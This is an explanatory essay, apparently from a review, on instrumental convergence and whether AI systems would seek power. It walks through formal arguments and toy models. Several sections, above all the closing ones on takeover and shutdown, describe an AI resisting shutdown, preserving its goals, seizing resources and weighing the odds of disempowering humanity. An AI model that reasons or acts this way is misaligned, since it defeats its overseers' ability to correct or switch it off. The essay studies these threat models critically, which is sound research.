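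An agent sometimes has reason to change its goals, as the threat to triple the family's bill showed. The program was open to that threat because another agent could read its code, but readable code can also benefit an agent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Bostrom allows for this and adds other exceptions. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also delete part of a complicated goal if that part is unlikely to be worth the resources needed to store it.

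People are a poor guide to whether other agents would preserve their goals, because people let their own goals drift and sometimes change them deliberately. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that such a person may already have wanted to become someone who cares in that way.

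### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished.

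It is hard to say when Marian failed to take the means to a goal she had. She painted on the first day, when she wanted a blue wall, and didn't paint on the second, when she no longer wanted one. A friend might say that she gave up something worthwhile, but that criticizes her choice of ends. Southan and colleagues distinguish *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons) from *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to the ends one has). The instrumental convergence thesis is only about means, so its defenders can't use the friend's criticism.

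The well-known *wide-scope* view of instrumental rationality fits this argument well. It requires people either to intend the necessary means to their ends or not to intend the ends, and Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* argues for it. Marian can meet this requirement by buying more paint or by giving up on painting the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes a third option, which is to stop believing that the means are necessary, and an objection that the options are not equally rational. For example, Marian would meet the requirement if she persuaded herself that painting a wall doesn't require paint, but she would be reasoning badly.

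Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that she won't get one unless she presses. Judged by that goal, a future with a blue wall is better than one without, even if she no longer wants the wall by then.

Southan and colleagues answer that pressing the button is a special case. They agree that Marian would normally be irrational to deprive herself of something she will need tomorrow, for instance by throwing away her brushes, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. She fails to finish the wall only after she has stopped wanting it finished, so she never fails at a goal she still has. They grant that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They argue that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, but they don't predict that a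 superintelligence would do it.

This answer works only if irrationality means failing at a goal one still has. If it means declining to take a step one can see is necessary, Marian is irrational on the first day. For an artificial agent, it is more useful to ask how the agent scores its options. Suppose an AI has two days and can make either ten paperclips or thirty cakes a day. It wants paperclips and makes ten on the first day. Overnight it can switch its goal to cakes without using any time or resources.

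| What the AI adds up | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Paperclips made on the first day | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Each day's output of whatever it wants that day | 20 | 40 | Switches |

The AI in the top row scores the whole future by its present goal, as the classic paperclip maximizer does, so it protects that goal. The AI in the middle row doesn't look past today. The AI in the bottom row looks ahead but scores each day by the goal it will have that day, so it would like to switch to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. All three can be equally good at finding means to their goals, so Southan and colleagues are right that this skill doesn't by itself lead an agent to keep its goals.

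This is limited comfort, because developers want AI systems that can carry out long projects. A system that cared only about today wouldn't plan for tomorrow's work, and one that could make itself want something trivial would be no more useful, so developers have a reason to build agents like the one in the top row. Southan accepts that this kind of argument is plausible, but points out that it depends on what sort of AI people are likely to build, whereas the thesis was supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Gallow, who uses decision theory rather than examples, does find a bias toward keeping one's desires, even when those desires are chosen at random.

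### What counts as promoting a goal?

Sharadin objects to Bostrom's argument as a whole, though he concentrates on resources. The first premise is that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Nearly every superintelligence would then have a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second. Bostrom seems to mean "makes success more likely", but he doesn't say more likely than what.

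Defining "promoting a goal" as making success more likely than if the agent did nothing fails in odd cases. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing, since even a polite follow-up would ruin the application. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing an action with the agent's chances just beforehand also fails. In another case, Artie wants tenure and will probably publish regularly, so the chance of getting it is about 91%. Publishing only occasionally would lower that to 75% and so count as harming the goal, although it is far better than never publishing, which would give Artie a 0.1% chance.

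Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Doing *a* rather than *b* promotes a goal G if

P(G | a) > P(G | b)

A reason to do one thing rather than another applies only when those are the options. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if they expect him to have to choose between the two.

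Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have, but the AI will seldom have only those two options. Sharadin suggests that people could guarantee it a moderate amount, as a basic income would. It would be dangerous for an AI to have a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals provide no such reason. A million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum, and it would hinder someone whose goal was to be middle-class.

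Sharadin also considers an account that doesn't rely on probability, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting another grain does this for the sand-counter, but owning a galaxy doesn't, because it leaves the count unchanged. Someone who replies that owning a galaxy makes a complete count more likely is relying on probability again, and again has to answer the question "more likely than what?"

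He is right that the alternatives matter, and an expected utility maximizer does compare its options this way. The gum example is less convincing. As the million paperclips example showed, extra resources can often raise a very high chance of success a little higher, and a maximizer will take even a tiny gain if it gives up nothing to get it. Sharadin's better answer is that pursuing resources is different from having them. Pursuing them takes effort, like becoming a billionaire, and can go badly wrong, like the raid on the data centre in the previous section.

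That answer doesn't work for every goal. Suppose a program's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Its chance of finishing is zero whatever it does, so it compares actions by the number of digits it can expect to get. Its own computers will certainly give it a trillion. It could instead try to seize enough computers for a thousand trillion, with a 1% chance of success and no digits at all if it fails. The attempt is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 trillion digits on average, so the program makes it, despite a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. A program whose goal was only the first trillion digits would not make the attempt, because its own computers are certain to produce them.

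So expected utility supplies the account of promotion that Bostrom's argument needs for open-ended goals like the pi program's. But Sharadin's other reply still applies. Bostrom's claim is about almost any final goal, and he hasn't shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. A reason to gather resources may also be weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent could value keeping its options open, as people do, without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe.

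## Can it be proved that most goals favour power?

Bostrom supported the instrumental convergence thesis with examples, but examples can't show what most goals have in common. Since 2016 several researchers have looked for proofs. They had to define power and choose how to count goals, and their answers depend a good deal on both choices.

### An agent that doesn't care about one region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent assigns a utility to each possible final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total across regions. It is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible final states have the same utility.

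A *cheap lunch* is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources it borrows and yields some extra. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce more energy than it takes to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch from a region it is indifferent to, so long as it can spare the resources to start. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from the region. An agent that cares a little about the region will do the same if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

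They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is a 1, a 0 or an X. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others.

Suppose the agent's favourite region starts as 000, and the region where people live starts as 101, the state they prefer. The agent values each 1 in its favourite region at 1 and each 1 in the people's region at *w*.

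| Value of *w* | People's region ends as | Favourite region ends as | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1X1 | 11X | 2 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 111 | 1XX | 1 + 3*w* |

If the agent left the people's region alone, it could burn one of its own bits to fix another, for a utility of 1 + 2*w*, but it can always do better by interfering. An agent that cares little about the people's region strips it, and one that cares a great deal fills it with 1s, although the people wanted a 0 in the middle.

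The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that the designers choose *w* in this model and would naturally make it large, so resources would flow toward people rather than away from them. But as the bottom row of the table shows, a large *w* helps people only if the agent values the right things about their region, and the AI that wanted smiles valued the wrong ones.

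Thorstad is more convincing when he points out that the argument from instrumental convergence was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given attitude to a region and work out what it would do, but they don't show how many possible goals come with that attitude. Their agent also knows everything about its universe and exists outside it, so the model can represent the agent's own survival only awkwardly.

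### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to count how many goals favour power. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action alone determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's patience. When γ is near 1, a reward in the distant future counts almost as much as one now. When γ is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for very little.

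Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state *s*, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front converts a total over an endless future into an average per step.

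Suppose a household robot can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that has shut down receives the same reward for ever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot that has stayed on can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

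These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all those functions gave shutdown the highest reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. To define "most reward functions" without relying on a choice of average, Turner and colleagues took a reward function and considered every way of assigning its rewards to different states. The table shows these assignments for the robot's three end states with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, assuming that the robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up.

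| Shutdown | Kitchen | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Two thirds of the relabellings favour staying on. If the robot had 99 places to settle instead of two, 99% of them would.

In any relabelling where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen makes staying on best. Different relabellings stay different after the swap, so staying on is best in at least as many relabellings as shutdown is. The relabellings where the garden is best add to the total for staying on. Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment with the right symmetry. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, then at least as many relabellings favour the action with more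 futures as favour the other. This holds for any starting reward function.

The result for the robot depends on its patience. If it looked only one step ahead, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for being on and undecided, and each would be larger in half of the relabellings.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but dropping the usual score. If a ghost will kill the player immediately for going left, most reward functions favour going another way, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score. The same reasoning can have harmless results. A robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because it can smash it later but can't put it back together.

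The worrying step is from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at other agents' expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture this step for patient agents but don't prove it. They add that they don't yet formally understand whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad tests this way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland gives the household robot eight slightly different ways to count sheep. There are now ten end states, eight of them in Dreamland, so 80% of relabellings favour going there. The reasoning that made most robots avoid shutdown now implies that most robots would go to Dreamland.

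If that conclusion is right, developers can easily avert the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. If it's wrong, that's probably because a sensible agent would see eight ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but points out that it abandons the argument from counting states, because an agent that would treat a large network of states much like a single shutdown state isn't choosing by the number of states.

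Many goals would depend on the differences between the kitchen and the garden, but most would not depend on how sheep are counted. Someone could defend the original result on those grounds, but they would have to judge which goals are realistic. The theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need that judgement.

Thorstad's other objection concerns the relabelled goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the options, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime, but that doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. An agent acts on the values it has, and the relabelled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad says he could not easily have ended up with values that favour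 crime, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change that.

It seems to me that a better theorem can't remove this objection, because it is about how agents come to have goals, which Turner and colleagues don't model. They acknowledge that some relabellings may be likelier than others, though their method counts each one equally, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

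Turner has since criticised the work more strongly than his critics have. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the results (MDPs are Markov decision processes). He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thinks it gives readers a badly unrealistic picture of reward. The agent in the theorem chooses whatever earns the most reward, but a network trained with rewards may end up pursuing something else.

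The note recommends a follow-up paper as more realistic, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which drops the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli ask only whether the agent's way of deciding is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that someone could redirect it from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the reward used in training. They find that many ways of deciding have this property, including some that are far from optimal.

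The household robot shows why so little is needed. If it picked its best end state 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random, it would still stay on in two thirds of cases, averaged over the relabellings. The same would be true if it always picked at random, because two of the three end states involve staying on. The result therefore covers many more systems than the original result did. But it is still a count across possible settings, so Thorstad's point about the old lady applies too.

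### Drawing desires at random

Gallow uses probabilities instead of relabelling. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives every complete history of the world a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount.

A history includes what Sia itself does, so a Sia that wants to calculate digits of pi might also dislike pausing to repurpose people's atoms. Gallow thinks an argument about the real world shouldn't rule out such a preference in advance.

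He first proves that, for any two plans A and B, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, even if one leads to conquest and the other to gardening. When there are more than two options, however, he finds three biases.

Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance, at least if its desires follow a bell curve. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a single history, and each of two others leads to one of two histories on a coin toss. The average of two random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single random number, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. It is best about 37% of the time, against just under 32% for each coin toss.

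Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and will certainly choose *a* if it changes its desires now. Keeping its desires lets it have whichever it prefers of two histories, one with *a* and one with *b*, while changing them leads to a third, in which it has new desires and *a*. If each of the three is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

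The last bias is toward having more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first day's prize only if that is the best of the five, so it has an 80% chance of waiting.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this isn't a bias toward survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans for this game begin with pulling the trigger, since only one plan takes the safe option straight away. With everything else equal, a Sia that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

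Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The effects of new technology are hard to foresee, so developing it may even leave more to chance. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely.

### The first step of most plans

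When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, one reader replied that comparing two complete plans doesn't test instrumental convergence, which is about early steps that many plans have in common. A plan that begins by improving technology may be no more likely to be the best than any other single plan, but almost all the best plans could still begin that way.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has ten moves, and its goal is to be at a particular one of 40 houses when they run out. Each house is equally likely to be the goal. On foot, the robot can pass one house per move, so it can get no further than the tenth. If it spends its first move fetching a bicycle, it can then pass up to five houses per move and reach any of the 40. So 30 of the 40 possible goals require the bicycle, and the other ten can be achieved with or without it.

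Gallow answered that two of the biases he had described work in opposite directions. Plans that gain power early are more numerous, because they lead to more choices, but they are less predictable. He wrote of the reader's own, much larger example, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out". The reader replied that one can remove both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of actions the same, and that improving technology would still be worthwhile.

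I think the reader is right about cases like the bicycle, which is cheap, safe and useful for every destination. The remaining disagreement is over whether gaining resources in the real world is usually like fetching a bicycle. It often isn't, as the example of seizing a data centre showed.

Other readers objected to the assumption that Sia's desires for different histories are independent. They would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, as a paperclip maximizer does when it likes a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as one with a million and one. Drawing a separate random number for every history would almost never produce a paperclip maximizer, or any other agent with a recognizable goal, so Gallow's results are mostly about agents whose desires have no pattern. He replied to one critic that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of,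 and asked for a better one. That is a fair request, because anyone who claims that most goals favour power needs some way of counting goals.

### Four kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to prove as much as possible while assuming very little about how goals arise. His agent maximizes expected utility and has random utilities for a finite set of outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, that no combination of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain to care which outcome it gets. He does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

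An agent can usually bring about only a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways and asks how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions.

| Kind of power | Position A is more powerful than B if | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
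| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More than half |
| Interiority | A lets the agent adjust any of B's lotteries slightly in every direction | Certain, or as good as certain |
| Inclusion after relabelling | The same as inclusion, once some outcomes have swapped places | At least half |
| Interiority after relabelling | The same as interiority, once some outcomes have swapped places | More than half |

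Tarsney thinks inclusion applies to survival, with a little idealization. An agent that is still running can usually do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened without it, but it can also do other things. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

A drinks machine can illustrate interiority. The old machine serves tea, coffee or water, each with probability 1/3. A new machine lets the customer move ten percentage points of probability from any drink to any other. Everyone who prefers some drinks to others is better off with the new machine. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power may work the same way, though Tarsney calls that connection more tenuous because few resources help with every goal.

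Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is anything one gets for free, such as birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will run risks for power. For example, a customer who wants only tea has a 33% chance of getting it from the old machine and a 43% chance from the new one. For a chance to use the new machine, this customer would accept up to about a 23% risk of getting no tea at all.

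The trouble with inclusion and interiority is that real choices seldom satisfy them, because almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. Relabelling makes comparisons possible in more cases, at the price of weaker results. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The left one gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with probability 1/3 and water with probability 1/6. The right one offers a choice between two lotteries:

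- tea 1/3, coffee 1/2, water 1/6
- tea 1/6, coffee 2/3, water 1/6

If tea and coffee swap places, the left button's lottery becomes the right button's first lottery, so the right button offers everything the left one does plus one more lottery. But people who prefer tea to coffee press left and people who prefer coffee press right, so either button is equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery is useful only to people who prefer coffee, and they would have pressed right without it.

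### Why no complete ranking works

Even with relabelling, many pairs of positions remain unranked. Given only his assumptions about how goals arise, Tarsney proves that no single score for power exists for which a random agent always tends to choose the higher-scoring position.

One pair of positions is enough for the proof. Suppose a machine serves one of four drinks at random, and the customer can press one of two buttons first. The *veto* button removes one drink and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The *boost* button raises the probability of one drink to 1/2 and leaves the other three with 1/6 each. An easy-to-please customer likes three of the drinks, and a hard-to-please customer likes only one. For both, a drink they like is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

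| Customer | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please customer wants protection from the one bad drink, and the hard-to-please customer wants a better chance of the one good drink.

Suppose that nearly all customers are easy to please, that the drink they dislike varies at random, and that there are a few customers of every other kind. This fits all of Tarsney's assumptions, and almost everyone presses the veto. If nearly all customers are hard to please instead, the assumptions still hold, but almost everyone presses the boost. A score that ranks one button higher would therefore fail for the crowd that prefers the other. A tie would fail for both crowds, because it would require customers to split evenly.

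Turner and colleagues' formula gives every state a number, but someone must first choose which reward functions to average over. The veto would score higher for the easy-to-please crowd, and the boost would score higher for the hard-to-please crowd. If each drink's utility is instead an independent random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1, both buttons have an average value of exactly 0.6, and half the customers press each.

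So predicting which kind of power an agent will prefer can require knowing something about its goals, although instrumental convergence was supposed to make that unnecessary. Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power. He thinks that, for someone who knows nothing about the agent, a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so on balance it might still be better to predict that the agent will seek power.

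The choice between the veto and the boost would disappear if a machine served whatever drink the customer asked for. No customer who cares only about the drink would prefer another machine. For this reason, Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

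## When would a desire for power lead to a takeover?

A *takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the world's future against the will of humanity. The theorems in the previous section are about which of two positions an agent would choose, and we can infer little from them about how much it would risk or sacrifice for the more powerful one. An AI might choose more power when it is offered but not attempt a takeover to get it, just as most people would accept a pay rise but very few would overthrow a government for one.

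### Robbing a bank

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve those goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad adds a third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that these agents would probably pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs this third claim.

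Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, so he pursues money, but not in catastrophic ways. A paperclip maximizer would rob the bank if it could get away with it, because it has no values that compete with paperclips.

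Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees, in reply to the objection that a misaligned AI would lack his scruples. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or have another goal that could grow to outweigh that concern. For example, an AI might value human control at 1,000 and each planet it can use for its own projects at 1. It would leave people in charge while it could reach only eight planets, but not once it could reach 10,000.

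Thorstad doubts that developers would build anything so badly misaligned. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours and explained why that would be wrong. Its answer counts against the idea that an AI must take instructions literally. But GPT-4o had nothing to gain by agreeing, so its refusal is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could acquire 10,000 planets.

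### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070. The table uses Thorstad's labels.

| Premise | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand the uses of power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power |
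| Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build and use them |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use |
| Power-Seeking | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power |
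| Catastrophe | That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential |

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and the probability of catastrophe is the product of all six. If each probability were 60%, the product would be a little under 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and had risen above 10% by May 2022.

Instrumental convergence supports two of the premises. If power helps with almost any goal, developers will struggle to find useful goals that don't give an AI a reason to seek it, which supports Alignment Difficulty. An AI whose goals have gone wrong will then probably want power, which supports Power-Seeking. Disempowerment doesn't follow from these two premises, because an AI might want a little more power without wanting all of it, or might expect to lose if it tried to take over.

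### The odds an AI would need

An expected utility maximizer would compare its best plan for a takeover with its best peaceful option. If *p* is the probability it gives the plan of succeeding, an attempt pays only if

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(peace)

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the left side is just *p*, so a takeover is worthwhile only if the probability of success is higher than the value the AI places on peace.

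| What the AI wants | What it can expect peacefully | U(peace) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished bridge | A 60% chance that the city pays for it | 0.6 | Above 60% |
| A lighthouse that stays lit for a century | A 95% chance that the coastguard maintains it | 0.95 | Above 95% |
| As many paperclips as possible | 1% of the paperclips it could make by seizing everything | 0.01 | Above 1% |

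All three AIs would be better off after a successful takeover, so Goal Realization is true of each. But the lighthouse AI would turn down a takeover plan with a 90% chance of success, while the paperclip AI would accept one with a 2% chance.

People can make peace more valuable to the AI by helping it with its goal, which is easiest when the goal is modest. Actions such as planning to replace the AI can make peace less valuable to it.

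The value of success depends partly on how much the AI would gain. A world in ruins has fewer working steel mills, and an AI that needed allies would have to share the gains with them. The value also depends on whether the AI minds what it would have to do. If the bridge AI disliked the violence enough to lower the value of success from 1 to 0.7, it would need a 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, chance of success. If success were worth less than 0.6, no chance of success would be high enough.

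What happens after a failure matters just as much. Suppose that after a failed attempt, the engineers retrained the AI and the city still had a 50% chance of building the bridge. Failure would be worth 0.5 to the AI, and it would need only a 20% chance of success because it would have little to lose. If failure led to something it valued at −1, it would need an 80% chance. The probability of success, *p*, depends on the AI's abilities, on how well people guard their computers and weapons, and on whether other AIs would help them.

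### The threat of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out what the threat of shutdown does to this choice. His AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. At each step, people switch it off for good with probability *s*. As in Turner and colleagues' model, a discount rate γ sets the AI's patience. Cooperating for as long as people let it run is worth

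1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

A takeover removes the risk of shutdown, but the AI misses one step's reward and loses a one-off amount C, so a takeover is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 and a takeover is worth 99 − C. The AI would therefore gain from a takeover if C were below about 49 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves the most important term, the probability of success, out of the inequality. The last column below includes this probability, for an AI that gets nothing if it fails but faces no other downside.

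| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 99 | 9% |

The decision also depends on how patient the AI is. If γ were 0.9 and the chance of shutdown 1%, cooperating would be worth about 9.2 and a free and certain takeover 9, so the AI would still cooperate.

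Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, and both sides know it, no peace between them is stable. Rational humans would try to switch it off first. The table shows how fear could make the situation worse. If nervous owners raised the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10%, an AI that had needed a 50% chance of success before acting would act on a one in eleven chance. An AI that didn't mind being switched off, perhaps because someone else would carry on its work, would be much less affected.

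### AIs that might lose

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, so it also has less motive to start one.

The two effects multiply. Imagine 100 AIs that each value a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and peace at somewhere between 0 and 1, with the values for peace spread evenly over that range. Each AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than the value it puts on peace.

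| Chance of success | AIs that try | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Cutting the chance of success to a tenth cuts the number of takeovers to a hundredth. This result depends on how the AIs' values are distributed. If all 100 AIs were like the paperclip AI, they would all attempt a takeover at a 10% chance of success, and about ten would succeed.

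If nobody can make robustly safe AIs, Shulman advises building ones whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. He also suggests credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. For example, a city that has promised to build a bridge could put the money in a trust from which no later mayor could withdraw it. But the AI has to believe the promise, which is harder if it expects people to break their word once it no longer threatens them.

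The failures in the table could also be terrible. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, says an AI has a *major strategic advantage* if it couldn't conquer the world but could cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. Such an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent, since great skill at cyberattacks or biological weapons might be enough.

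Sotala also explains why an AI might act on poor odds. An AI without rivals would usually do better to wait and prepare, but if it has rivals, waiting gives them time to move first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today, but expects a competitor to take over next year and leave it a 5% chance of getting what it wants. It then does better to attack now. Sotala calls a world full of such AIs "the wars of the desperate AIs". Competition could therefore lead to earlier and clumsier attempts. People would be more likely to survive these attempts, but might not contain them before they did enormous damage.

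### When winning is easy

Carlsmith later concluded that the classic versions of the argument depend heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, it hardly needs to consider failure, so a slight preference for taking over is enough reason to try. If it has many ways to take over, its scruples may not stop it either. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to killing people might still build another system that kills them.

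The AI must also make plans, consider takeover as one of them, and stick to the plan it chooses. It must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful, which rules out Gallow's milk-delivery AI.

Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Leaving home for a month to conquer the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but they would obviously stay home. An AI that could conquer the world with almost no sacrifice of its other goals wouldn't face that choice. A weaker AI might have only one or two routes to power, and an imperfect aversion to lying or violence might be enough to block them all. Imperfect training is therefore more useful than the classic argument suggests, at least until AIs become much stronger.

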